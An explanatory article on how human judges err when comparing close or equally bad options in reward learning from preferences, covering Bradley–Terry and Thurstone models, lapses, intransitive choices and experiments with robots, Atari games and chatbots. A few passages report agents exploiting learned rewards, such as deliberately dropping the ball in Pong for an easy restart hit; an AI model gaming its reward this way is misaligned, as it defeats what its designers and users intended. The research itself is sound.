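# Human error in teaching AI by comparison: options that are close or equally bad

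## Teaching by comparison and what counts as a mistake

In learning from comparisons, a person trains an AI system by picking the better of two examples of its behaviour. A program estimates a scoring rule from many such choices, and the system then trains to score well on it. Much of the early work used simulated robots and video games. The same method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now a standard way to train chatbots.

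Suppose a simulated robot called Walker, which has three limbs meeting at one joint, is learning to walk, and a person compares two clips of it, each a second and a half long. In one, it topples forward, and its central joint slides a little to the right before it hits the ground. In the other, it stays upright but goes nowhere. Someone who wants a walking robot could argue for either clip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the contractors who judged such clips a written rule that put the joint's movement to the right first and used height only to break ties. The toppling robot wins under that rule. The contractors could also press a key for "tie" or for "can't tell".

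Designers ask for judgments like this because the alternative is to write a reward, a formula that scores behaviour moment by moment, and for most useful tasks nobody knows how. Christiano and colleagues give the example of scrambling an egg. A rough formula over the robot's sensor readings will often yield a robot that does well by the formula and badly by the egg. A comparison only requires the person to recognise good behaviour. They need not be able to perform it, which is a relief when the task is a backflip on one leg. (In robotics a "demonstration" is often a person performing the task for the machine to copy. Here it means the behaviour on show to the judge.)

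### From answers to behaviour

A comparison, then, is a question that shows two options and asks which is better, and the judge is whoever answers it. Robotics papers call the judge a teacher. The method of Christiano and colleagues runs in a loop:

1. The current policy, the program that controls the robot, acts in the simulator. Software cuts the recording into short clips and pairs them up, favouring pairs on which several copies of the reward model (step 3) disagree.
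2. The judge answers. A "tie" counts as half a vote for each clip, and a "can't tell" removes the pair from the data.
3. The reward model, a neural network that assigns a score to each moment of behaviour, adjusts until its scores fit the answers collected so far.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, changes the policy so that it earns more of the predicted reward.
5. The changed policy behaves differently, so new pairs go to the judge.

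Collecting new comparisons throughout training matters. When the team collected every comparison at the start, one agent playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on forever. With new comparisons throughout, agents trained on 700 answers nearly matched those trained on the true reward in the simulated robot tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour of human time.

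Step 3 needs an assumption about how a judge's answers depend on the value of the clips. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

P is the probability that the judge picks clip A, rA is the total reward of clip A summed over its moments, rB is the same total for clip B, and exp is the exponential function. Training adjusts the reward model's estimates of rA and rB to make the judge's actual answers as probable as possible.

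The formula depends only on rA − rB, the difference in value between the two options, called the gap here. The judge picks A half the time when the gap is 0, 73 percent of the time when it is 1, 95 percent when it is 3, and more than 99 percent when it is 5. Mistakes are therefore more likely when the options are close. How good the options are overall makes no difference, since subtracting 100 from both totals leaves the probability unchanged. The formula therefore assumes that people can tell two terrible clips apart as easily as two excellent ones with the same gap, which could be false.

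### Wrong by what standard?

To call an answer a mistake, a researcher needs a standard to check it against. The most convenient one is a simulator's score, which is hidden from the learner but available to the experimenter for any pair of clips. Much of the robotics evidence relies on it. But the score may measure things people can't see or don't want. Christiano and colleagues had to remove the penalties for large joint forces from their robots' scores because people can't see those forces in a video. Human answers trained a four-legged robot called Ant to walk better than answers computed from the score did, apparently because the judges were told to favour a robot that was standing upright.

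Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, collected human preferences in a simple delivery game and found that a model based on the quality of the decisions in a clip predicted them better than a model based on summed reward. The two models can favour different clips. If one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet reached, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape, only the scrape loses points within its clip, so the summed score favours the car that is about to crash. Most people would presumably choose the escape, which would count as a mistake under the hidden score. Published mistake rates, such as the 5 to 10 percent that *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports for its human judges, may therefore include some sensible answers based on something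 other than summed reward.

Where a fact can be checked, it provides a firmer standard for what counts as a mistake. If two chatbot answers give different dates for a treaty, at most one date is right. But checking facts doesn't determine which answer has the better tone, tact or length, and a factually correct answer can still be the less useful of the two. For some requests, there is no correct preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a detailed answer may please one user and seem too long to another.

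Many datasets use the majority verdict of several judges. This hides real differences of taste, and it fails completely when the judges share a bias, because they then agree on the wrong answer. The verdict can also depend heavily on which judges are included. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined people's ratings of how harmful prompts were. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. The less consistent raters had also been more lenient, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, so their ratings differed systematically from the others'.

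The remaining standard is the judge's own later answer, which at least tests people only against their own opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who had rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These were ratings of single replies, but comparisons of two greetings would probably not have been much more consistent. Repetition can't expose a consistent misreading, such as a judge always taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designers meant "emotionally supportive".

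None of these standards is good enough alone, and a result that holds under one may not hold under another. A claim that judges make more mistakes in some situation means that they disagree more often with a particular standard.

### Noise, lapses and bias

Mistakes also differ in their source. A near-tie is a comparison whose gap is small relative to the judge's noise, such as two Walker clips in which the joint travels 30 and 31 centimetres. A judge might pick either clip, and pick the other one the next day. Near-tie noise is error that grows as the gap shrinks.

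A lapse is a slip that can happen however wide the gap between the options is. The contractors answered with the left and right arrow keys every three to five seconds, for hundreds or thousands of pairs, so they were bound to press the wrong key sometimes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming in their reward model that a fixed share of answers are random. According to *Residual Reward Models* (2025), near-tie noise makes a judge unreliable on close comparisons but not biased, whereas lapses corrupt easy and hard comparisons alike and so produce answers that no reward function can explain.

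Systematic bias pushes judgments in the same direction across comparisons, and the standard example is length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists common sources of error in preference data, including favoring longer answers because they look more helpful and favoring fluent answers that are wrong. Asking more people, or asking again, tends to average out lapses and noise from near-ties, but it leaves a shared bias in place and makes the result look more certain.

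None of these descriptions fits well when a judge has no preference but must answer anyway, because there is no right answer.

### B-Pref, a benchmark with both beliefs built in

Human answers are slow and expensive, so researchers who want to compare learning methods often simulate the judge. For years the simulated judge was perfect. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, objected that real people are not, and built a benchmark around a simulated teacher with adjustable faults. It has access to the hidden score and follows its rules in a fixed order:

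- If even the better clip scores below a threshold, the teacher skips the pair.
- Otherwise, if the gap is below a threshold, it answers "equal".
- Otherwise it picks a clip, either strictly by score or at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. A short-sighted version discounts each step by a further 10 percent the further it lies from the end, so that in a 50-step clip the opening step counts for less than 1 percent of the closing one.
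- Finally, a mistake-prone version reverses its choice 10 percent of the time.

The thresholds change as the robot learns, so a clip counts as bad only relative to the robot's current performance. Each threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average score over a clip of the same length. If that average is 25, the teacher calls a tie when the two clips' scores differ by less than 2.5, and skips the comparison when both clips score under 2.5.

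These rules encode two common beliefs about human judges, that they struggle when the options are close and that they struggle when both are poor. The second case is a both-bad pair, meaning a comparison in which neither option is acceptable, however much the two differ in quality. In these cases the teacher calls a tie or declines to answer rather than making a mistake, which is what Lee and colleagues suppose a person would like to do. They defend both rules as plausible, but the benchmark can't show whether real judges behave this way.

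Lee and colleagues tested how a teacher's faults affect learning, using two learning methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks and giving the teacher one fault at a time. Both methods did fairly well whenever the teacher's answers were correct, including when it skipped pairs or called ties, but often did badly when it gave wrong answers. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that shifts every answer slightly towards a tie, barely helped. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot called Quadruped, the robot walked better after learning from teachers that called ties or skipped pairs than from the perfect teacher.

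Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) later published results for each teacher in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. The table gives those for PEBBLE, the stronger of the two methods in B-Pref. A score of 1 means the robot did as well as one trained directly on the hidden score.

| Simulated teacher | Quadruped, 2,000 answers | Walker, 1,000 answers |
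|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Calls ties | 1.1 | 0.88 |
| Skips | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Short-sighted | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Random (Bradley–Terry) | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Mistaken 10% of the time | 0.55 | 0.76 |

Each figure averages ten runs, which varied considerably, with standard deviations of roughly 0.13 to 0.26. The drop on Quadruped under wrong answers is far too large to be due to chance. The advantage of calling ties is smaller, but with PEBBLE it appeared on both robots at every number of answers that Metcalf and colleagues tried. A plausible reason is that an "equal" answer trains the reward model to give the pair similar scores, while a bare "A" on the same pair pushes the scores apart. The bottom two rows don't show which kind of error is worse, because the random teacher and the mistaken one may not give the same number of wrong answers.

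Papers are inconsistent about the rule in the skip row, which drops pairs when both options score low. Metcalf and colleagues describe their skipping teacher as one that discards a random tenth of the pairs, regardless of quality. Lee and colleagues, in discussing their results, describe skipped pairs as ones "with similar behaviors", although their own rule tests for low scores. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), which adapts the B-Pref teachers to judgments of single clips, drops labels with a fixed probability. The rule for near-ties has stayed more or less the same over five years of reuse, but the rule for both-bad pairs keeps changing, which suggests that few people have thought hard about it.

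Even with the near-tie rule, B-Pref's teacher may make fewer mistakes than real judges. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) argue in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that a non-expert may not notice that two clips are similar, and so will give a wrong answer where B-Pref's teacher would have called a tie. Their simulated teachers make more errors as the clips grow more alike.

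The two beliefs are easy to confuse because bad options are often close as well. Christiano and colleagues warned their contractors to expect "a lot of ties" in a pendulum-balancing task when comparing clips where the pendulum had already fallen. Two fallen pendulums are both bad and nearly tied, so a mistake in comparing them could come from either the badness or the closeness. Separating these causes requires pairs in which both options are bad but one is much worse, such as a chatbot answer with one serious error and another that is nonsense throughout.

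There is strong evidence that close options cause mistakes. The evidence is mixed on whether equally bad options cause additional mistakes because they are bad, beyond any caused by their closeness.

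## Why close options are misjudged

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, mistakes become more likely as the gap between the options shrinks, but the formula doesn't explain why a person who can see both options would ever pick the worse one. The standard explanation comes from a theory that psychologists applied early on to handwriting, when educational researchers were building scales of handwriting quality. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out what people reveal when they say which of two specimens is better.

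### Noisy impressions

Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. A judge who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will sometimes give different answers. So the judge's impression of each specimen must fluctuate. On any one occasion, a specimen looks a little better or worse than it usually does, and the judge picks whichever looks better.

In the simplest version of the theory, an impression is the option's true value plus random noise. The noise follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread, σ, for every option, and the noise on one option has nothing to do with the noise on the other. A comparison involves two impressions, so the difference between them contains two lots of noise. Independent noises add by their squares, which gives the difference a spread of √(σ² + σ²), or σ√2. The judge makes a mistake when this noise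 points the wrong way and is bigger than the gap:

P(correct) = Φ(gap / (σ√2))

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose σ, the noise in the judge's impression of each option, is 1.2 and the true gap between the options is 1. The noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of 1.7, so the gap is 0.59 standard deviations, and Φ(0.59) is 0.72. The judge therefore picks the better option 72 percent of the time. In the other 28 percent of cases, the worse option looks better to the judge.

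Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, pointed out that Thurstone's simplest case and the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry formula belong to the same family. In both, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two values. With σ set to 1.2, the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point.

| Gap | Correct, Thurstone (σ = 1.2) | Correct, logistic |
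|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no right answer) | 50% (no right answer) |
| 0.5 | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 98.2% |

No experiment of ordinary size could tell these columns apart. The predicted mistake rates differ by a large factor only at very wide gaps, where mistakes are rare. At a gap of 6, the logistic curve predicts about one mistake in 400 answers and Thurstone's predicts about one in 5,000. Both rates are implausibly low for a contractor who presses an arrow key every few seconds.

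### Slips and the error floor

Christiano and colleagues set the share of random answers in their reward model at 10 percent. If λ is the chance of a lapse, the formula becomes:

P(correct) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−gap))

The first term is λ/2 because a random answer is right half the time. With λ at 0.1, the judge gets at least 5 percent of answers wrong however wide the gap is. (The floor for B-Pref's mistake-prone teacher is 10 percent, which corresponds to a λ of 0.2.)

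The lapses barely change the error rate when the options are nearly tied, raising it from 37.8 to 39.0 percent at a gap of 0.5. At a gap of 5, they raise it from 0.7 to 5.6 percent, eight times as many mistakes.

The lapse term reduces the effect of a single slip on training. The reward model's penalty for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that answer. Suppose it correctly scores clip A 8 points above clip B, but the contractor hits the wrong key. Without the lapse term, the model gave that answer a probability of about 1 in 3,000, so the penalty is 8. If the scores were 9 apart, it would be 9. Training can reduce this penalty by pulling the two scores together, even though A really is much better. With the lapse term, the penalty levels off at about 3, so the slip pulls the scores together much less. Similarly, if a judge picks the better clip in 95 of 100 very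 one-sided pairs, the plain formula fits those answers best with a gap of 2.9, whatever the true gap is.

The 10 percent was an assumption, and a convenient round one. Nobody had measured how often those contractors slipped.

### Why near-ties are slow as well

In Thurstone's model, a person gets one impression of each option and answers at once. Real people take time to decide, and they take longer when the options are close. People make fewer errors on easier choices and answer them faster, two findings that *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) traces back more than a century.

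The drift-diffusion model accounts for both. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Each thing the judge notices pushes the total up, towards answering A, or down, towards answering B. On average the total drifts towards the better option at a speed v, which is proportional to the gap, but random fluctuations of strength s jostle it on the way. The judge answers A when the total reaches an upper bound, a, and B when it reaches the lower bound, −a. For this simple version the results are exact:

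P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh is close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. When the gap is wide, the decision therefore takes about a/v, the distance divided by the speed. As the gap approaches zero, the mean time rises to a²/s². The drift is then so weak that the total wanders until chance carries it to one of the bounds, which can easily be the wrong one.

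Since v is proportional to the gap, the accuracy formula is again the logistic curve, so a judge who collects noisy evidence until there is enough of it will answer as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The model also predicts that closer options take longer to judge. If an exact tie takes 4 seconds on average, a gap of 1 on the scale of the table above takes 3.7 seconds, a gap of 2 takes 3.0 and a gap of 4 takes 1.9.

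A more careful judge sets the bounds further apart. At a gap of 1, doubling the bounds raises accuracy from 73 to 88 percent, and the answer takes 3.3 times as long. At a gap of 0.1, doubling them raises accuracy only from 52 to 55 percent, and the answer takes about four times as long. Telling judges to think harder about near-ties therefore slows them down a lot and leaves their accuracy close to chance.

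The model describes behaviour well. Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, had people rate consumer goods one at a time and then choose between pairs of them. The further apart the two ratings were, the faster people chose and the more often they chose the item they had rated higher. (They were also faster when they liked both items, which the simple version of the model does not predict.) Response times therefore carry information about the gap between the ratings that a recorded choice of "A" alone lacks.

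It is less certain whether the brain literally adds up evidence like this. Frömer and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and looked for a signal that climbs until the moment of choice. The best candidate peaked more than half a second too early and was stronger for easy choices, when it should have been weaker. They then reanalysed four earlier studies, separating activity that follows seeing the options from activity tied to the response, and the supposed sign of accumulation disappeared. The formulas for accuracy and time can still hold, since they only have to fit what people do.

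### Differences too small to notice

In all the models so far, even a tiny gap tilts the answer a little. But a small enough gap may have no effect at all. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory of preference on that idea. Earlier theories had generally assumed that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C.

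Differences too small to notice can add up to one that people notice. The usual example is a row of 401 coffee cups, in which the first contains one cube of sugar and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more, so the last contains five. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can taste the difference between the first and the last, and most people will prefer one of the two.

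Luce called the resulting structure a semiorder. In its simplest form, a judge prefers the better of two options only if their values differ by more than a threshold, the just noticeable difference, and is otherwise indifferent. Luce's theory lets the threshold vary with the level of value, so a judge could notice smaller differences between good coffees than between bad ones.

A few thousand answers, used to train a reward model, are too few to show whether judges have a strict threshold or follow Thurstone's theory. If the gap between the first cup and the last is 4, so that each step is worth 0.01, the logistic curve predicts that a judge picks the better of two neighbours 50.25 percent of the time. It would take roughly 150,000 tastings of a single pair to distinguish that from guessing. With a strict threshold, the judge would be guessing, so no number of tastings would reveal a preference.

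Ties can still mislead a reward model. A judge with a threshold who answers "tie" means only that the gap is too small to notice, but counting the tie as half a vote each way pulls the two scores together. A reward model trained only on 400 ties between neighbouring cups would learn that one cube and five cubes taste the same. It also needs some comparisons between distant cups. Similarly, a company that tested each new version of a chatbot only against the previous one could approve a long series of changes that each made it imperceptibly worse. Comparing the latest version with the first would expose the damage.

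### Choices that go round in a circle

Thresholds can also produce choices that contradict each other when options differ in more than one respect. Tversky describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by 3 points or less, the employer chooses the one with more experience. Suppose three applicants have scores of 110, 113 and 116, and six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but prefers the third to the first because a 6-point difference is too large to ignore.

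Tversky's first experiment tried to induce this pattern with five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and won slightly more often, up to e, which paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Cards showed each payoff as a number but each probability only as the black part of a disc, so the odds of neighbouring gambles looked much alike. In a preliminary session, 18 Harvard undergraduates chose between neighbours and between a and e. Tversky kept the eight who mostly chose the higher payoff between neighbours but the better odds between a and e. Over five weekly sessions, these eight saw every pair 20 times, mixed with decoys, and had to choose each time. In each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

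Six of the eight students had circular preferences, based on which gamble they chose more often in each pair. One student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but chose a over e only 15 percent of the time. Random error should have produced circles in both directions, but all of these ran in the predicted one. Another student told Tversky the rule was to take the higher payoff when the odds were close and the better odds otherwise. When asked whether that could lead to circular choices, the student said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

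The spacing of the gambles affected how many students showed the pattern, as it should if small differences cause it. Of 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern in a short session with the original gambles. Only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and 8 did when he made the steps in payoff smaller.

A second experiment used imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again screened 36 students, kept 15, and gave each one sets of applicants with scores spaced to suit that student's apparent threshold. The students' choices formed circles in 30.7 percent of the sets of three applicants, compared with the 19.9 percent expected from noisy but consistent judges, and none of the students had noticed the circles.

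### How much of it was noise?

The statistics in the first experiment were faulty, and a reanalysis in 1985 found only one of the eight students significantly inconsistent. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober then raised a more basic objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They imagine a professor who always meets a student at whichever of three places is nearest. The professor teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the nearest place changes. Over a term, the professor chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. The totals form a cycle, although the professor ranked the places consistently within each day.

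In such a mixture of consistent rankings, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) cannot exceed 1 for any three options. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one of Tversky's eight students broke this rule by a significant amount. The student with the 75, 85, 80, 85 and 15 percent choices broke it in six places, but by margins that chance could explain (p = 0.34). They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two broke the rule significantly, and both came from the same person. They also criticized Tversky for not letting people say they had no preference. People forced to choose without a preference will pick each gamble about half the time, and their choices can easily form a circle by chance.

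More recent evidence favours Tversky. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed his original data and four replications, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. With corrected statistics, three of Tversky's eight students had significantly circular majorities. One was the student followed above, for whom a Bayesian comparison also counted against the mixture of rankings. Across the five studies, data were available for 90 people, and the data from 41 of them strongly supported a model that produces circles. Those 41 included 4 of the 18 people in the replication that had found almost no circles.

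The circles were also predictable, which is perhaps more persuasive. In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues used people's choices in one set of questions to predict who would produce circles in another. Of the 29 people they expected to produce circles, 20 did, compared with 5 of the 31 they expected not to. The two groups would not have differed this much if the circles were pure noise.

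Response times also suggest that near-indifference doesn't explain all circles. If a circle is an accident of near-indifference, at least one of its choices should be slow. In two data sets that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues examined, 54 and 90 percent of the circles consisted entirely of choices faster than the person's own median. With a stricter test that makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, they still found a substantial number of circles that noise cannot explain. Ranyard and colleagues had already used one of the two data sets, so this support isn't fully independent.

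Some people do make systematically circular choices, at least between gambles designed to produce them. The evidence for the threshold explanation is weaker. Among the people with circular choices, Ranyard and colleagues found clear support for the threshold model in 4 cases and for a rival model in 31. In the rival model, a person weighs the difference in odds against the difference in payoff, without ignoring either.

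### One fixed value and equal noise

A reward model can't represent circular preferences, because it gives each option a single score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the 200 choices of Tversky's first student gives all five gambles nearly the same score. The fitted model predicts no split more lopsided than 56 to 44, although the student's choices between neighbouring gambles split at least 75 to 25. The model therefore scores strong but conflicting preferences as near-ties. The same thing happens with the professor's meeting places, but there the cause is that the values change from day to day. It can also happen when many judges contribute answers. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgments only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features.

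The assumption of equal noise is just as doubtful, as Thurstone acknowledged when he recommended the simple formula only for "rather coarse scaling". The full law gives each option its own spread and replaces σ√2 with √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂), where r is the correlation between the two noises. Suppose a judge's impressions of computer code are twice as noisy as those of small talk. If the judge gets a gap of 1 right 72 percent of the time in small talk, the judge will get the same gap right only 62 percent of the time in code, and a reward model using the simple formula will estimate that gap at less than 0.5.

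The correlation can raise or lower accuracy. It is positive when, for example, a judge in a generous mood overrates both specimens. The shared part of the error cancels out in the comparison, so a correlation of 0.5 raises accuracy at that gap from 72 to 80 percent. If one fine specimen makes the other look worse, the correlation is negative, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers accuracy from 72 to 68 percent. Thurstone expected both effects and guessed that the correlation would be close to zero for complicated things like handwriting.

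Some inconsistency may come from conflict between the options' features rather than from this kind of noise. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) gave people the same pairs of lotteries repeatedly and found that the difficulty of the task did not explain why they switched choices. Switching was more closely related to conflicts between prominent features, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes. A judge torn between a helpful answer and a safe one might switch for the same reason, even if the two answers are not close.

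Finally, the "true value" in Thurstone's law is the judge's own typical impression, which can be wrong. On the logistic curve, a judge who gives longer answers an undeserved bonus of 1 still chooses the shorter answer 95 percent of the time if it is better by 4. If it is better by only 0.5, the judge chooses it 38 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

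## How often people misjudge close options

To test Thurstone's formula or the logistic curve on real people, researchers need pairs with a known gap between the options and many answers at each size of gap. Few experiments have both, and those that do are small and define a correct answer differently. But wherever researchers sorted pairs by closeness, people did worse on the closer ones or changed their minds about them more often.

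### Robots with better and worse posture

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) made the cleanest measurement of how often people misjudge close options. They trained a simulated four-legged robot called ANYmal to walk in 25 postures, combining five body heights with five angles of tilt. Five participants then watched pairs of videos. Above each pair was a reference video of the ideal posture, in which the body was level and 45 centimetres off the ground. Participants chose the video closer to the reference or answered "Can't decide". All five judged the same 105 pairs, in different orders, and took about seven seconds per answer.

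A formula determined the correct answer. It expressed each robot's errors in height and tilt as fractions of a fixed range, added them and divided the sum by the square root of 2. An error of 8 centimetres in height added 0.14 to the total, as did an error of 4 degrees in tilt. The correct answer was the robot with the smaller total, and the gap was the difference between the two totals.

Participants answered "Can't decide" about 60 percent of the time on the closest pairs. They did so less often as the gap between the options grew, and never above a gap of 0.4. For example, a robot in the ideal posture and one that is 16 centimetres too low and tilted by 4 degrees are 0.4 apart. When participants stated a preference, they were right more than 80 percent of the time at every level of closeness, and always right above a gap of 0.3.

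A forced choice would have hidden most of this. If the participants had tossed a coin on the 60 percent of the closest pairs they couldn't decide, and had still been right on 80 percent of the other 40 percent, their accuracy on the closest pairs would have been about 62 percent. The logistic curve gives the same accuracy at a gap of 0.5 on its own scale.

A strict threshold like the one Luce described would produce only right answers and "Can't decide", so the wrong answers on close pairs suggest noise as well. Some of them may not be mistakes, though, because participants could weigh height and tilt as they liked. The formula treats 8 centimetres of height and 4 degrees of tilt as equally bad, but someone who minds tilt more would clearly prefer a robot that is 8 centimetres too low to one that tilts by 4 degrees.

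### Short clips of running robots

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, used a task closer to ordinary reward learning. Judges watched pairs of 1.5-second clips and picked the one that better met a written goal, such as making a simulated two-legged cheetah run as fast as possible. The study compared their choices with the simulator's hidden score. The judges gave 60 answers at each of several score differences, and they agreed with the score less often as the difference shrank. *CLARIFY* (2025) found the same decline on two robot-arm tasks and a walking task, where labellers also skipped more of the close pairs.

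The direction of this result is clear, but the exact shape of the curve isn't, because with 60 answers a match rate of 65 percent is uncertain by about 12 points either way. Mu and colleagues also did the judging themselves. They had set out to show that close clips cause errors, and they knew the tasks well, which probably made them more accurate than contractors would have been.

The instructions gave the judges little help with the hardest pairs. If two cheetahs ran at similar speeds, they were to prefer the one that had travelled further, which in clips of equal length is the one with the higher average speed.

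Judges who can skip doubtful pairs may be very accurate on the rest. For *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), the authors themselves compared a robot arm's attempts to open a drawer, and their answers matched the true ranking on 97.6 percent of the pairs they decided. That figure excludes the pairs they skipped, which were presumably the closest.

### When people and the score disagree

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports far higher error rates. In two datasets in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen, human answers contradicted the simulator's reward 60 and 55 percent of the time. The paper attributes this to exceptionally noisy labels, but noise from near ties can't push the error rate above 50 percent. Unless the 60 percent is a sampling accident, reversing every answer would have improved the labels. It seems more likely that people judged the pen-turning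 by different criteria from those in the reward function, or that there was a problem with the data.

In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers compared clips of robots, with each clip's total reward displayed above it to help with ambiguous pairs. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower reward because the robot's movement in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect. These answers are a poor guide to how people judge close pairs, since the volunteers could see which clip had the higher reward.

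### Mistakes in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gives a mistake rate of 5 to 10 percent, which includes every kind of error on both easy and hard pairs. Contractors with no background in reinforcement learning compared 1.7-second game clips, and could also call a pair equal or impossible to compare.

To test how much such mistakes matter, the researchers replaced the contractors with a simulated judge that answers by the game's score, and made it give wrong answers at various rates. They trained agents on nine games, with 6,800 answers for each. Mistake rates of 5 to 10 percent had a minor effect in most games, but significantly worsened the agents' performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze of rooms and rarely scores.

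The scarcity of points in Montezuma's Revenge is a plausible reason for its sensitivity to mistakes. A pair is a tie when neither clip contains any reward, and such ties were common in that game. Most of the information then comes from a few answers, so a mistake in one of them does more harm. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because points are also scarce in Private Eye, and the paper does not describe that game as especially sensitive to mistakes.

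Random mistakes also explain only part of the trouble with human answers in Montezuma's Revenge. The human judge penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, human answers again led to clearly worse play than the simulated judge's answers did, because the human judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. An agent could gain by dropping the ball, since the restart offered an easy hit.

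In two of the other games, the reward model missed some small differences between clips. In Q\*bert, the player covers tiles by hopping onto them. The reward model trained on human answers did not learn the difference between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip, while the one trained on simulated answers did. This hardly mattered over longer stretches of play. In Enduro, a racing game, points accumulate with speed, so two almost identical clips can differ by a point, and the simulated judge still prefers the higher-scoring one. The reward model failed to learn many of these differences even from perfect answers. It learned about crashes and other large events instead, and the agent played well.

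### Chatbot answers by strength of preference

Chatbot answers have no simulator score, so researchers often sort pairs by how strongly the judge prefers one answer. In 2023, Meta used more than a million of its own comparisons to train its Llama 2 chatbots. The judges chose the better of two answers and rated how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, then checked how often each model gave the judge's chosen answer the higher score on comparisons held back from training.

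| Judge's stated preference | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

These figures measure how often a reward model agrees with human judges, and either can be wrong, so they don't show how often the judges are right. If a judge picks the truly better answer 60 percent of the time and a model does so 75 percent of the time, they will agree on 55 percent of pairs, provided their mistakes are independent. The figures also change with the model. On helpfulness pairs with a "significantly better" answer, the safety model agreed with the judges 64.6 percent of the time, while the helpfulness model agreed with the same judgments 80.7 percent of the time.

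If the model's mistakes are independent of the judges' mistakes, the model can't agree with the judges more often than they are right. The top row would then mean that the judges were right on at least 94.3 percent of the safety pairs they felt strongly about. But a reward model learns from its judges and can pick up their biases. If both overrate long answers, they will agree on some pairs where both are wrong, and the judges' true accuracy could be lower. Meta found that its judges also agreed with one another more often when the answers were more distinct.

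### Asking the same people again

Researchers can check people's judgments without a reward model or an outside standard by asking the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person, and the other did not. Ten people came back three days later and repeated 75 judgments without seeing their earlier choices.

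When people compared the same answers twice, they preferred the same one both times in 51 of 75 cases (68 percent). They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 percent) when they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6 percent) when they had called it "slightly better". Because the slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers left them out when testing their models.

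An AI model had screened 100 candidate pairs for each person and kept the 15 with the largest differences due to the stored facts, so the answers in each pair weren't close in wording. Evidently, two answers can read very differently and still be nearly tied for the person who asked the question.

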